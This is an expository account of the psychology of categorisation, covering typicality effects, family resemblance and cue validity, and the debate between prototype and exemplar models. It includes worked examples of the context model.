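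Arnold Glass and Keith Holyoak's 1975 marker search model treats knowledge as a network of stored links, such as those from robin to bird and from bird to animal. People answer "true" when they find a suitable path, and they try paths in an order that depends on how often the two words occur together. A direct link from chicken to animal, for example, may come before the link from chicken to bird, which would explain why people can be slow to confirm that a chicken is a bird. People answer "false" when they find a contradiction, such as two links marking chickens and robins as separate kinds of bird.

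The two models make opposite predictions about some false sentences. "All women are men" relates two very similar concepts, so the feature comparison model predicts that people will reject it slowly. But "men" is the contradiction that comes to mind most readily, so the ordered search model predicts a quick rejection. Holyoak and Glass had people complete sentences such as "All women are ..." with something false, then timed other people judging the completed sentences. People rejected the common completions faster than the rare ones, although they rated the common ones as slightly more related (4.88 against 4.47 on a seven-point scale). This favours the ordered search model. But they rejected absurd sentences, which were rated only 1.76 for relatedness, about as fast as the common completions, and neither model had predicted this. Shoben and colleagues reported new experiments that they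 believed seriously qualified these results.

They also found a flaw in how the network stores contradictions, which involves the shortcut links that the model uses to explain typicality effects. Two links with the same label mean that their categories do not overlap. The shortcuts from canary and chicken to animal need the same label because no canary is a chicken, but the link from bird to animal needs a different one because canaries are birds. Mammals do not overlap with any of these three categories, so the link from mammal to animal would need both labels. Giving it both causes further problems elsewhere.

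The frequency explanation also assumes that words for typical items occur more often near the category name, which nobody had shown. Shoben and colleagues counted how often the item and category name in each of their 72 pairs appeared within two lines of each other in a million words of printed English. The counts had a correlation of .00 with the time people took to confirm that the item belonged to the category. This evidence is weaker than it looks because most pairs seldom appeared together, but it does not support the frequency explanation.

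In 1979, McCloskey and Glucksberg proposed a third account, the property comparison model. In this model, people compare properties of the item and the category, and each comparison counts as evidence for or against membership. They answer once enough evidence has accumulated on one side, with no separate stage for checking definitions. People are faster to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, because a robin matches on most properties and a penguin has more mismatches to offset.

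Suppose, in a simplified version, that people answer as soon as either matches or mismatches lead by three, and that 90% of comparisons are matches for a robin but only 70% for a penguin. The robin then needs 3.7 comparisons on average and the penguin 6.4. A bat that matches on 40% of comparisons would wrongly pass as a bird 23% of the time. Requiring a lead of five cuts such mistakes to 12%, but it raises the averages to 6.3 for the robin and 12.1 for the penguin, more than doubling the gap between them.

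McCloskey and Glucksberg tested this by changing only the false sentences. In one condition these paired unrelated categories, as in "All pears are vehicles", and in another they paired related ones, as in "All pears are vegetables". When the false sentences paired related categories, people took longer to confirm the true sentences, and the difference between typical and atypical items grew. The model predicts this because people need more evidence to avoid accepting a false sentence that seems close to true.

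An ordered search does not obviously explain this result, since the path from pear to fruit should take equally long to find whatever the other sentences are. The feature comparison model explains it better, because people could become stricter about when to skip the second stage. But if all the false sentences pair unrelated terms, the first stage alone could sort every sentence correctly. That stage takes equally long for all items, so the typicality effect should disappear, yet it only shrank. A defender of the model could reply that people do not adjust their standards as far as they might.

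When McCloskey and Glucksberg used reversals such as "All fruits are pears" as the false sentences, however, the typicality effect was no larger than with unrelated false sentences. Perhaps people reject reversals easily because fruit in general lacks the particular properties of a pear.

Hampton pointed out two other weaknesses. McCloskey and Glucksberg had chosen typical and atypical items by production frequency, so their items differed in both respects. Also, differences between response times tend to widen when people slow down for any reason. In a 1988 experiment, Hampton had separated typicality from production frequency. Adding related false items increased the effect of typicality from 18 to 48 milliseconds but hardly changed the effect of production frequency (40 and 37 milliseconds), whereas a general slowing would have enlarged both.

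In a 1997 paper, Hampton looked for a change to the task that would alter the effect of production frequency (how often people list an item when asked to name members of a category) but not the effect of typicality. Some participants judged whether a swift was a creature before they judged whether it was a bird. He expected the first judgment to reactivate links from the word "swift", which should mainly help items that people seldom list. The earlier judgment had the intended effect when the false items were easy to reject. The difficulty of the false items, by contrast, mainly altered the effect of typicality. Hampton concluded that people sometimes retrieve a stored link between item and category, and also compare the two for similarity.

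### The familiarity objection

All of these models explain the delay for atypical items in terms of categories. McCloskey challenged this explanation in 1980, arguing that atypical items are often unfamiliar and that people may simply take longer to recall what an unfamiliar word means. If so, the response times would provide little evidence about how people represent categories such as birds or furniture.

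One reply is to use materials that nobody has seen before. Rosch, Carol Simpson and Scott Miller did this in 1976 with dot patterns, stick figures and strings of letters. In the version that Shoben and colleagues describe, people learned to sort 12 strings into two categories. Some strings shared more letters than others with the rest of their category. People learned these sooner, classified them faster, rated them as more typical and produced them more often from memory. The results were similar even when the less typical strings had appeared more often during learning, so greater exposure cannot be the cause. Similarity within a category is therefore enough to create typicality effects, although the experiment doesn't show that it creates them in natural categories such as birds.

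With everyday words, researchers have to separate the variables statistically, and their first attempts gave conflicting results. James Chumbley found in 1986 that typicality did not help to predict categorisation times once he took account of how strongly items and categories brought each other to mind. Two later studies, by Casey in 1992 and by Larochelle and Pineau in 1994, found that typicality did help. Hampton suspects that Chumbley's procedure encouraged guessing. It repeated only nine categories, so someone who saw "robin" could guess that "bird" would come next. All three studies used no more than eight items per category.

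Hampton's experiment used 531 words from 12 categories, and each participant saw each word only once. Other people from the same student population had rated the words separately for typicality and familiarity, after instructions that explained the difference. Familiarity alone correlated .56 with categorisation time, compared with .66 for typicality, so McCloskey had good reason to be concerned about familiarity.

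Hampton then entered all the variables into one analysis. Moving from the most to the least typical item added 292 milliseconds to the predicted time, and moving from the most to the least frequently produced item added 103. Rated familiarity made almost no further difference once the analysis accounted for words that some people did not know. Each additional percentage point of people who did not know a word added 6 milliseconds. McCloskey's objection therefore holds for words that some people do not know, but familiarity explains little of the typicality effect among words that everyone knows.

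Typicality's separate contribution is still modest. The full analysis accounted for 63% of the variation in times, and removing typicality lowered this by 5.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for production frequency. These figures are small because the predictors overlap so much that most of the variation they explain can't be attributed to any one of them.

Familiarity could also make an item seem more typical in the first place. If so, statistically controlling for familiarity would remove part of typicality too. Malt and Smith (1982) examined this question in *The role of familiarity in determining typicality*, and Hampton counts them among those who reported effects of familiarity.

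Hampton's analysis of response times shares a problem with Rosch's ratings. The lowest point on his typicality scale meant "not in the category", so some of the 292 milliseconds may reflect doubt about membership. He removed those ratings when he analysed how often people said "yes", and typicality still predicted acceptance better than anything else, while familiarity and production frequency did not predict it. People sometimes rejected supposed members because the word was ambiguous or they did not know it. The only other reason he found was that the items were poor examples, even in the view of people who accepted them as members.

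## What makes an item typical, and how stable typicality is

Most categories have no example that stands out before people learn the category, so Rosch's natural prototypes cannot explain in general why people rate a chair as more typical furniture than a lamp. People must learn what is typical from the members they come across. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) proposed that an item is typical if it shares many attributes with other members of its category and few with members of other categories.

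### Scoring family resemblance

An attribute here is anything people mention when they describe an item, such as "has legs" or "you drive it". Rosch and Mervis gave each attribute a score equal to the number of category members that have it. An item's family resemblance is the sum of its attributes' scores. The table shows this calculation for five pieces of furniture, with three invented attributes each.

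| Item | Attributes (number of the five items that have each) | Family resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | has legs (4), wooden (2), you sit on it (2) | 8 |
| Sofa | has legs (4), you sit on it (2), soft (2) | 8 |
| Table | has legs (4), wooden (2), flat top (1) | 7 |
| Bed | has legs (4), soft (2), you sleep on it (1) | 7 |
| Lamp | gives light (1), plugs in (1), has a shade (1) | 3 |

No attribute belongs to all five items. The lamp has as many attributes as the chair, but scores much lower because no other item shares them.

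This way of scoring gives the step from one item to two the same weight as the step from 18 to 19. Rosch and Mervis doubted that the two steps matter equally, so they also added up the natural logarithms of the attribute scores. An attribute that only one item has then adds nothing, since the logarithm of 1 is 0. The lamp scores 0 on this version and the chair 2.77.

For Experiment 1, they took 20 items from each of six categories, covering the full range of Rosch's typicality ratings. Each of 400 students received one item from each category and had 90 seconds to list each item's attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were clearly false. If an attribute listed for one item was obviously true of another, the judges credited it to both, but they could not add attributes of their own.

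Four categories had one attribute that applied to all 20 members, and two had none. In three of those four, the attribute also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" does for fruit. Family resemblance still closely predicted the order of the typicality ratings.

| Category | Correlation between family resemblance and typicality | Attributes shared by the five most typical items | Attributes shared by the five least typical items |
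|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | .88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | .92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | .85 | 16 | 0 |
| Weapon | .94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | .84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | .91 | 21 | 0 |

The logarithmic version gave nearly the same correlations, from .84 to .93.

The counts of shared attributes suggest why people find it plausible that categories have definitions. When Rosch and Mervis described their results to audiences, people insisted that all furniture must have many attributes in common, even though they could not name one without a counterexample. This may be because the word "furniture" brings to mind chairs, sofas and tables, which do have a lot in common.

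The scores may partly measure how many properties students could think of. Malt and Smith later found that people list fewer properties for atypical words, and a short list lowers an item's score whatever the item is like. Rosch and Mervis reported that their items had about equal numbers of attributes, so this is less likely to explain their own result. They also tested the result without using lists. Fifteen people per category rated how similar each pair of items was, and multidimensional scaling turned the ratings for five of the categories into maps. Items with higher family resemblance tended to lie nearer the centre of the map, with correlations from .89 to .95.

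### Cue validity and neighbouring categories

Family resemblance scores leave out the second half of the hypothesis, that typical items have little in common with other categories. Cue validity takes both halves into account. It is a conditional probability, the probability that something belongs to a category given that it has a certain attribute:

cue validity = P(category | attribute) = frequency of the attribute in the category / frequency of the attribute in all relevant categories

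Suppose that 18 out of 20 birds fly, 12 out of 20 insects fly, and no other categories are relevant. The cue validity of flying for birds is then 18/30, or .6. If all 20 birds have feathers and no insects do, the cue validity of feathers is 1. Flying and feathers add similar amounts to a bird's family resemblance (18 and 20), but feathers are much better evidence that something is a bird.

Psychologists had treated adding up cues and comparing an item with a prototype as rival theories of categorisation. Rosch and Mervis argued that the two are compatible. If the most typical items are those whose attributes have the highest cue validity, people can compare a new object with a typical one and benefit from the cues without adding them up.

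The second half of the hypothesis was hard to test for furniture, because furniture has no obvious neighbouring categories. When Rosch and Mervis asked people what something might be if it was not furniture, the answers were too varied to use. They therefore tested it indirectly in Experiment 2, by asking another 400 students to write down three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more clearly the expected category dominated the answers. The correlations ranged from .67 for vegetables to .83 for furniture.

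In Experiment 3, 150 students listed attributes for pictures of cars, trucks, aeroplanes, chairs, tables and lamps, with 15 pictures of each, and 32 others rated how good an example each picture was. Family resemblance again predicted typicality, with correlations from .69 for lamps to .94 for cars. In Experiment 4, Rosch and Mervis used chairs and cars, which have obvious neighbouring categories. They counted how many attributes each chair shared with sofas, stools and cushions, and how many each car shared with trucks, buses and motorcycles. The more attributes a picture shared with these categories, the less typical people found it (correlations of −.67 for chairs and −.86 for cars).

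People already knew all these categories, so the correlations cannot show that shared attributes cause typicality. Rosch and Mervis therefore had 30 students learn invented categories of letter strings. One category consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, with the letters of each string shown in scrambled order. No letter occurs in all six strings. The two middle strings share the most letters with the others and have a family resemblance score of 21, compared with 15 for the first and last. While learning categories built like this, students made an average of 2.8 errors on the middle strings and 5.5 on the outer ones. After practice, they still classified the middle strings faster (560 against 692 milliseconds), and they ranked them as more typical. None of these differences appeared in a control category whose strings all had the same family resemblance.

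Experiment 6 changed only the competing category. Each string in the control category now shared anywhere from none to all five of its letters with strings in the competing category. Students made an average of 7.1 errors on the strings with the least overlap and 12.6 on those with the most, and ranked the low-overlap strings as much more typical. Overlap with a competing category can therefore create differences in typicality by itself. When overlap worked against family resemblance, it could also cancel the advantage family resemblance had given.

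These experiments show that shared attributes can make items typical, but they do not rule out other causes. Rosch and Mervis expected frequency and conspicuous features to matter too. They presented family resemblance as a description of how attributes are distributed among items, not as an account of how people judge typicality.

### The basic level

Cue validity may also explain why people usually call something a chair instead of furniture or a kitchen chair. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called this middle level the basic level. They measured how well a category stands out by adding up the cue validities of its attributes. Furniture has a low total because its members have few attributes in common. Kitchen chairs have many attributes in common, but they share most of them with living room chairs, so those attributes are poor evidence that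 a chair is a kitchen chair. Chairs have a higher total because they have many attributes in common and share fewer of them with other categories at the same level.

The total can be greater than 1, so it is not a probability. If it were the probability of belonging to the category, the broadest category would always have the highest value, since every chair is also a piece of furniture.

In a series of experiments, Rosch and colleagues found that the basic level is the broadest level at which members of a category share many attributes, have similar shapes and call for similar movements when people use them. It is also the level at which children first sort and name things. Even when all members of a category share many attributes, some can be more typical than others. The pictures of chairs in Experiment 3 had much more in common than items of furniture do, but people rated some as better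 chairs than others because of the attributes that varied.

### Categories made up for a purpose

Children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket all belong to the category of things to take from one's home during a fire, though they have little in common. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) used that name for categories that people rarely think about and put together to achieve a goal. Participants saw sets of six items for categories such as "things that could fall on your head" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". They picked out the members and then ranked all six by how good a member each was.

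Ad hoc categories, such as ways to escape the Mafia, have differences in typicality as marked as those in common categories. Hardly anyone has a well-established concept of ways to escape the Mafia, so people don't need one to judge some ways as better examples than others. Barsalou suggested that people compare items with whatever idea of the category they have at that moment, and that this comparison produces differences in typicality in any category.

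In a 1985 study, Barsalou examined what these judgments depend on. He compared ordinary categories with goal-derived ones, such as clothes to wear in the snow, and tested several possible sources of typicality:

- Central tendency is an item's average similarity to the other members, which is close to family resemblance.
- An ideal is a property that would serve the category's goal best, such as having no calories for things to eat on a diet.
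- Frequency of instantiation is how often people think an item occurs as a member of that category. It differs from general familiarity, since people may know dogs well but rarely come across one as a birthday present.

In ordinary categories, central tendency was the best predictor of typicality, although ideals also contributed. In goal-derived categories, typicality depended on ideals and frequency of instantiation, but not on central tendency. For example, a down jacket is an excellent example of clothes to wear in the snow because it is extremely warm, whether or not it resembles the other clothes.

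Scott (2003), in *Some New Evidence for Concept Stability*, accepts these results but thinks they do not undermine Rosch's account of ordinary categories. On this view, people may well assemble the category "things to eat on a diet" when asked about it, while "bird" and "furniture" have a stable structure based on resemblance. Evidence that ideals can outweigh resemblance in an ordinary category would make this division harder to defend.

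### Experts on trees and hunters of turkeys

Such evidence comes from people who work with trees. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area (taxonomists, landscapers and parks maintenance workers) and 20 students to rate 48 species as examples of a tree, using Rosch and Mervis's instructions. In an earlier study, experts had sorted the same species into groups, which gave a measure of how similar each tree was to the others. Lynch and colleagues also recorded each species' usual height, how common it was on local streets, and how many experts had put it in a group of "weed trees". Weed trees tend to have weak wood, drop messy fruit or leaves, or grow where people don't want them.

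If central tendency determines typicality, the experts should have preferred trees of average height. In fact, they preferred tall ones. White oak, sugar maple and bur oak ranked highest, while the lowest places went to grey dogwood and American elder, which grow to about 13 and 9 feet. With other factors held constant, the correlation with typicality was −.59 for weediness and .54 for height, compared with .35 in size for central tendency. (Lynch and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of variance, but they are partial correlations. Squaring them gives 35%, 29% and 12% of the variation that the other factors leave unexplained.)

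The experts' ratings differed somewhat by job. Maintenance workers' ratings depended mainly on weediness and less on central tendency. Landscapers' and taxonomists' ratings depended on height and weediness but not on central tendency. The three groups still broadly agreed, with correlations of .75 to .81 between their average ratings.

The students' ratings followed familiarity, with a partial correlation of .88, rather than ideals or resemblance. But familiarity with a species cannot be the whole explanation, because the tree they rated most typical was the Amur maple, which few of them had heard of. They probably relied on the word "maple". The weeping willow was the most familiar tree but ranked only 13th for typicality, perhaps because of its unusual shape.

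There are reasons to be careful about these results. The experts may have rated weedy trees lower simply because they disliked them, despite the instruction to ignore such feelings. Height is hard to explain as an ideal, since Lynch and colleagues could not identify any goal of the experts that it served. They suggest that height matters because it distinguishes trees from shrubs. If so, the finding fits the part of Rosch and Mervis's hypothesis that concerns neighbouring categories, which a measure of similarity among trees does not test. However, typicality rose with height even among trees far too tall to be mistaken for shrubs.

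We can learn even less about resemblance from the students' results. Lynch and colleagues used scientific classification as a substitute for measuring how similar the students thought the trees were. Someone who does not know what a hackberry looks like cannot judge how closely it resembles an elm.

Scott Atran found a similar contrast between cultures. In his 1999 study, as Lynch and colleagues describe it, he showed 104 pictures of Central American birds to the Itzaj Maya of Guatemala and to students at the University of Michigan. In both groups, small perching birds such as sparrows were the most similar to other birds on average. The students also considered them the "truest" birds, but the Itzaj chose birds of the turkey family. They explained that the wild turkey has tasty meat and is very beautiful.

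The Itzaj and the students therefore agreed about which birds resemble the rest but not about which are the best examples. This suggests that typicality depends partly on what people do with the members of a category. But the Itzaj were asked for a "true" bird, and that wording may have led them to name the finest bird instead of the most representative one. The Himba who picked perfect shapes as best examples may have interpreted their question in a similar way.

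### Barsalou's case against stable concepts

In 1987, Barsalou went further and argued from results like these that people construct a concept of "bird" each time they rate how typical a robin is, rather than retrieving a fixed one from long-term memory. He called the idea of an unchanging concept in memory an "analytic fiction". In his view, the constructed concept uses part of what people know about birds, and which part depends on the context.

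Barsalou's first evidence was that people agree less about typicality than Rosch's correlations between group averages suggest. He correlated the ratings of every pair of people, and according to Scott, the average correlation in 20 groups ranged from .30 to .60. People's own ratings also changed over time. When they rated the same items again, up to a month later, their two sets of ratings typically correlated at about .80.

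Scott replies that a correlation of .80 is not worrying. People's ratings changed mostly for moderately typical items, where a seven- or nine-point scale allows several reasonable answers. When Barsalou later had people rank items instead of rating them, they were more consistent with themselves and with one another. Some of the apparent instability therefore comes from how people use the scale.

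Typicality ratings are also more consistent than the lists people give of a category's members or properties. When Francis Bellezza asked people to list the members of categories on two occasions a week apart, the overlap between a person's two lists was .69. For lists of properties, it was only about .50. Scott takes the greater consistency of ratings as a sign that judging a given item draws on something stable, whereas recall depends more on what happens to come to mind.

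Barsalou's second line of evidence was that typicality changes with context. In experiments by Emilie Roth and Edward Shoben (1983), people who had read that two secretaries gossiped over a beverage during their midmorning break rated tea and coffee as much more typical beverages than people who had not read the sentence. In Barsalou's own research, American students rated robins and sparrows as highly typical birds from an American point of view, but chose swans and peacocks when he asked them to take a Chinese one. Medin and Shoben (1988), in *Context and Structure in Conceptual Combination*, found that even one extra word can reverse the order, since people consider small spoons more typical than large ones, but large wooden spoons more typical than small wooden ones.

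Scott answers that the context changes which concept people use, not the concept itself. Someone who reads about the secretaries may be rating tea against "beverage that secretaries drink in the morning" rather than "beverage". This is convincing for wooden spoons, which are a different category from spoons. In the beverage case, though, it makes the dispute hard to settle with changes in ratings, because if every change counts as a switch to a different concept, none can count against stable concepts.

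Barsalou also tried to show that the same items can have different sources of typicality. His participants read descriptions of imaginary people in two groups. The groups differed in how often their members jogged and read newspapers, and in overall resemblance. When Barsalou called the groups physical education teachers and current events teachers, typicality depended on jogging or reading the news. When he called them Q programmers and Z programmers, it depended on overall resemblance. Scott objects that people already had concepts of the two kinds of teacher, which would have led them to ignore most of the other information, such as how often someone watched films. Only the programmer categories were new, so participants had to learn those from the descriptions. The experiment shows that prior knowledge affects which attributes matter for typicality, but it doesn't show that an existing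 concept changes from one occasion to the next.

### A test without lists

Scott noticed a weakness in the evidence for family resemblance that would support Barsalou's position. In most rating studies, people see all the items from a category together on one page. They could work out what the items have in common and rate each one against that. Typicality would then correlate with family resemblance even if nobody had a stored concept of the category.

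To rule out this possibility, Scott had 31 students rate single items on a computer, drawn in random order from ten categories. On average, nine items from other categories came between two from the same category. Another 32 students rated four of the categories in booklets, as in earlier studies. The two groups' average ratings correlated at .90 to .95. For the six categories taken from Rosch's norms, the new averages correlated with hers at .81 to .97 in absolute value, although almost 30 years separated the two sets.

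The list on the page therefore has little effect on average ratings. The average correlation between two people is a better test for concepts that people assemble individually. For the four categories that both groups rated, this correlation fell from .46 with booklets to .39 without them. Most of the drop was in animal and fish. Scott attributes it to ambiguous names, since "animal" may or may not include humans and "fish" can mean a creature or a food. That seems right, but it also means that the list had been helping people decide what the category name meant.

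Barsalou's later theory and a related one that the philosopher Jesse Prinz published in 2002 are easier to reconcile with Scott's results. Both allow for a small default concept that people retrieve from memory and add to as the situation requires. Without the list, people have very little context, and a default concept would produce stable ratings then too.

### Personal differences that last

If typicality depends mainly on the occasion, two people who give ratings in the same session should agree about as well as one person does across two sessions. Hampton and Passanisi (2016) compared these two kinds of agreement in *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*. Students in Sicily rated 12 items from each of six categories, including fish, tools and sports, then rated them again two weeks later. The researchers excluded some students for answering carelessly or apparently copying from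 one another, which left 20 in the final analysis.

A student's two sets of ratings, made two weeks apart, correlated at .62 on average, while the ratings of two students in the same session correlated at only .37. Both figures are low partly because Hampton and Passanisi chose items of middling typicality, on which people were likely to differ. A later study used rankings and included one very good and one very poor example of each category, and the figures rose to .73 and .52. The gap remained, so people have lasting views of their own about what is typical. Passing context and careless use of the scale cannot explain differences that last this long.

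The students also rated how important various features were for deciding whether something belonged to a category. These ratings varied just as much from person to person, correlating at .60 within a person and .32 between people. Most theories predict that people who differ in their typicality ratings also differ in which features they consider important. For instance, a student who considers darts and billiards good examples of sports should think skill more important to sport than physical exercise.

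To test this, Hampton and Passanisi calculated how similar each pair of students was in their typicality ratings and, separately, in their feature ratings. Pairs who were similar on either task tended to be similar on the same task two weeks later (correlations of .28 for typicality and .33 for features). But similarity in typicality ratings hardly predicted similarity in feature ratings. The correlation was .07, no higher than the .09 found when the two tasks covered unrelated categories, such as typicality for fish and features for tools.

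The result is too low to be explained by unreliable measurement. The final comparison used each student's average over both sessions, which is more reliable than a single session. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the figures of .28 and .33 suggests that a perfect match between the tasks would have produced a correlation of roughly .47. The correlations in two further groups of students were .05 and −.07. In the study with rankings, the correlation was .15, compared with .05 for unrelated categories, a difference just short of statistical significance.

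This is compatible with Rosch and Mervis's finding, which concerned averages. Hampton and Passanisi confirmed that the features they used predicted average typicality well over a wide range of items, with correlations averaging .80. People generally find items typical if they share many attributes with their category, but when two people disagree about how typical an item is, their opinions about its features do not explain why.

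One possible reason is that people were asked which features matter for deciding membership, but they may use different features to judge typicality. People may also be poor at reporting which features guide their judgments. Hampton and Passanisi prefer a third explanation, that people draw on different stored knowledge for the two tasks. Someone might rate how typical darts is of sports by thinking of other sports they know, but rate the importance of skill by thinking about sport in general. Hampton later wrote that this research had tried and failed to connect the two kinds of difference. Two further studies have found a connection under certain conditions.

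## Whether the mind stores a prototype or remembered examples

People largely agree about which items are typical, classify those items faster and name them sooner. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), Rosch called the prototype a "convenient grammatical fiction", because experimenters observe only judgments of how typical various items are. Rosch therefore resisted concluding that each person has stored a typical bird and compares other creatures with it. A single prototype literally exists only in some artificial categories, such as those an experimenter makes by distorting one original pattern.

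Rosch argued that facts about typicality do not settle how people compare an item with a category, in what form they store the category, or how they learned it. A child could learn what a typical coat is by keeping count of coats' attributes, by remembering particular coats, or from an adult who says "Now that's a real coat." The facts do rule out any model that predicts that people verify good and bad examples equally fast, or that they search through the members of a category in random order. Rosch thought that a list of necessary and sufficient attributes would probably not be enough to explain the findings, but that many other kinds of representation could.

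### What a prototype model claims

Hampton, in *Concepts as Prototypes* (2006), gives the theory a more definite form. A person stores a set of attributes for a category, and some attributes carry more weight than others. To classify an item, the person measures how well it matches the set and accepts it if the match reaches a threshold. In the simplest version, the match is the sum of the weights of the attributes that the item has:

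similarity to prototype = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here w is the weight of an attribute, and m is 1 if the item has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone's prototype of a bird consists of feathers (0.3), wings (0.2), laying eggs (0.2), flying (0.2) and singing (0.1), with a threshold of 0.6. A robin scores 1. A penguin scores 0.7 if its flippers count as wings, so it is a bird but an atypical one. A bat scores 0.4, so it is not a bird.

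The prototype in this model is a summary of the category's attributes, not its most typical member. It can record that apples may be red, green, brown or yellow, although a single apple with all four colours would be very unusual. It can also include non-visible attributes, such as the use of furniture for sitting, sleeping and storing things, and some versions of the theory add causal relations between attributes.

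Psychiatrists have used a rule of this kind explicitly. According to Hampton, the American Psychiatric Association adopted prototype definitions in the 1994 edition of its diagnostic manual. Under these definitions, a patient may qualify for a diagnosis by having a certain number of the listed symptoms for a given period, so two patients with the same diagnosis can have rather different symptoms.

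The prototype model explains typicality, but Hampton doubts that typicality is good evidence for it. Barsalou's work on ad hoc categories showed that people can rank the members of almost any category by typicality. John is a more typical name for a British man than Tyrone, but presumably not because it is more similar to other names. Even when typicality depends on similarity, the similarity need not be to a prototype.

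### Models without a summary

Some of the best evidence for stored prototypes came from experiments with dot patterns. In 1968, Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort distorted versions of a few original patterns, without showing them the originals. When people later saw the originals, they classified them nearly as well as the patterns they had practised on, and better than other new patterns. In similar experiments, accuracy over the following days fell more for the practised patterns than for the originals. People seemed to have formed a summary of each category from the examples and remembered it better than the examples themselves.

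Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, showed that a memory containing nothing but examples could produce the same results. Theirs was one of the first exemplar models, in which people classify an item by its similarity to remembered instances. In their version, called the context model, a person compares the item with a remembered example on each dimension, such as colour or size. A match counts as 1. A mismatch counts as a number s between 0 and 1, which is lower if the two values are very different or if the person pays close attention to that dimension. The overall similarity is the product of these numbers:

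similarity(x, y) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The probability of putting item x in category A rather than category B is then

P(A) = (sum of x's similarities to remembered members of A) / (sum of x's similarities to remembered members of A and B)

People's answers can follow this formula without their doing the arithmetic in their heads. This will happen if an item reminds them of one example, and each example's chance of coming to mind is proportional to its similarity to the item.

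The context model multiplies similarities across features, so a single difference can outweigh any number of matches. A mannequin resembles a human being in shape, size and clothing, but nobody who knows it is lifeless counts it as human. If the mismatch between living and lifeless has a value of 0, the whole product is 0. If the similarities were added instead, the other matches would still count in the mannequin's favour. The context model can therefore treat being alive as a nearly necessary feature without assuming that people store a definition.

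Robert Nosofsky generalised the model in the 1980s to dimensions that vary continuously. Smith and Minda (1998), in *Prototypes in the Mist*, use this version:

distance(x, y) = c × (w₁|x₁ − y₁| + … + wₙ|xₙ − yₙ|)

similarity(x, y) = e^(−distance)

The weights w add up to 1 and represent how a person divides attention among the dimensions. The sensitivity c represents how sharply the person tells examples apart. The choice formula stays the same. Although the differences now add up to a distance, the similarities on each dimension still multiply, because e^−(a + b) equals e^−a × e^−b. If every dimension has only two values, coded 0 and 1, the model is the same as the original context model, with s equal to e^(−cw) for each dimension.

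### A triangle and a circle

In their second experiment, Medin and Schaffer tested a case where the two kinds of model made different predictions. They had 32 people learn to sort nine cards into two categories by guessing and then hearing whether they were right. The combinations of colours, shapes, sizes and numbers varied from person to person, but one possible set was as follows.

| Category A | Category B |
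|---|---|
| one large red triangle | one small red triangle |
| one large red circle | one large green triangle |
| two large red circles | two small green circles |
| two small red triangles | one small green circle |
| two large green triangles | |

The most common values in category A are red, large, triangular and double, so its prototype is a pair of large red triangles, a card no one saw during training. The single red triangle in category A matches this prototype on three dimensions, while the single red circle, which differs from the triangle only in shape, matches on two. A prototype model that adds up the matches therefore predicts that people will find the triangle easier than the circle, or equally easy if they ignore shape.

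The context model predicts the opposite. The triangle differs on only one dimension from one other card in category A and from two cards in category B (the small red triangle and the large green one). The circle differs on only one dimension from two other cards in A and from none in B. Suppose each mismatch has a value of 0.2. The triangle's similarity to category A is then 1 for itself, 0.2 for the card that differs on one dimension and 0.04 for each of the three cards that differ on two, or 1.32 in total.

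| Card | Summed similarity to A | Summed similarity to B | Probability of answering A |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large red triangle | 1.320 | 0.410 | .76 |
| One large red circle | 1.416 | 0.128 | .92 |
| Two large red triangles (new) | 0.840 | 0.090 | .90 |

The last row shows why typicality effects cannot distinguish between the models. The learner has stored nine cards and no summary, yet does better on a prototype they have never seen than on a triangle they have practised. The prototype closely resembles four of the five cards in its own category and none in the other. Similarly, a robin resembles many of the birds a person remembers and few of the other animals. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores the idea that typicality ratings are judgments of an item's summed similarity to stored examples. Medin and Schaffer also assume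 that people answer faster when the evidence for a category is stronger, which predicts the usual effect on response times.

The model also explains why people forget prototypes more slowly. Medin and Schaffer treat forgetting as a loss of distinctiveness, so that mismatches count for less as time passes. A practised card then increasingly reminds people of similar cards in the wrong category. This affects a prototype less because that category usually contains few cards similar to it. In their first experiment, people's ratings of the practised cards kept only 41% of their distance from chance after a week, compared with 64% for the new cards that people had classified reliably at first.

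During training in the second experiment, people made an average of 4.9 errors on the triangle and 3.3 on the circle, as the context model predicts. In the test that followed, they classified the triangle correctly 78% of the time and the circle 88%, but the difference in their ratings was not statistically reliable. They put the unseen prototype in category A 94% of the time, and not one of the 32 recognised it as new. (That is less remarkable than it sounds, since they mistook 87% of all new cards for old ones.)

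Medin and Schaffer repeated the experiment with simple drawings of faces. Only 14 of 32 people mastered the task. Those 14 made fewer errors on the face that corresponded to the circle than on the comparison face, and all of them classified it faster. But over the whole group the difference in errors was not reliable, and in the test after training people classified both faces correctly 97% of the time. The models' predictions for the full set of items were also almost equally accurate. For the faces, the rank correlation between predicted and observed classifications was .92 for the context model and .89 for its rival, which gave extra weight to faces people had seen before. The experiments are therefore evidence against a purely additive prototype in learning these categories, but the context model's advantage was often small.

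### Linear separability

Two categories are linearly separable if attributes can be given weights so that every item in one category has a higher total weight than every item in the other. The nine cards meet this condition. If red, large and double count for one point each and shape counts for nothing, every card in A has at least two points and every card in B has at most one.

A model that adds up matches to a prototype can sort all the items correctly only if the categories are linearly separable. Multiplying the matches doesn't help, because comparing two products amounts to comparing two sums of logarithms. If people rely on such prototypes, they should find it especially hard to learn categories that are not linearly separable.

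Medin and Schaffer's first experiment used categories of this kind, and 27 of 32 people mastered them. In 1981, Medin and Paula Schwanenflugel published experiments that also challenged the prediction that people find linearly separable categories especially easy.

Smith and Minda later used nonsense words to compare linearly separable categories with ones that were not. People sorted the words into two categories, each with a six-letter prototype, such as "gafuzi" and "wysero". When the categories were not linearly separable, each also contained an exception that shared five of its six letters with the other category's prototype. After 392 trials, people classified 81% of these words correctly, against 84% for linearly separable categories with the same average similarity among their members. After 560 trials in a second experiment, the figures were 86% and 89%.

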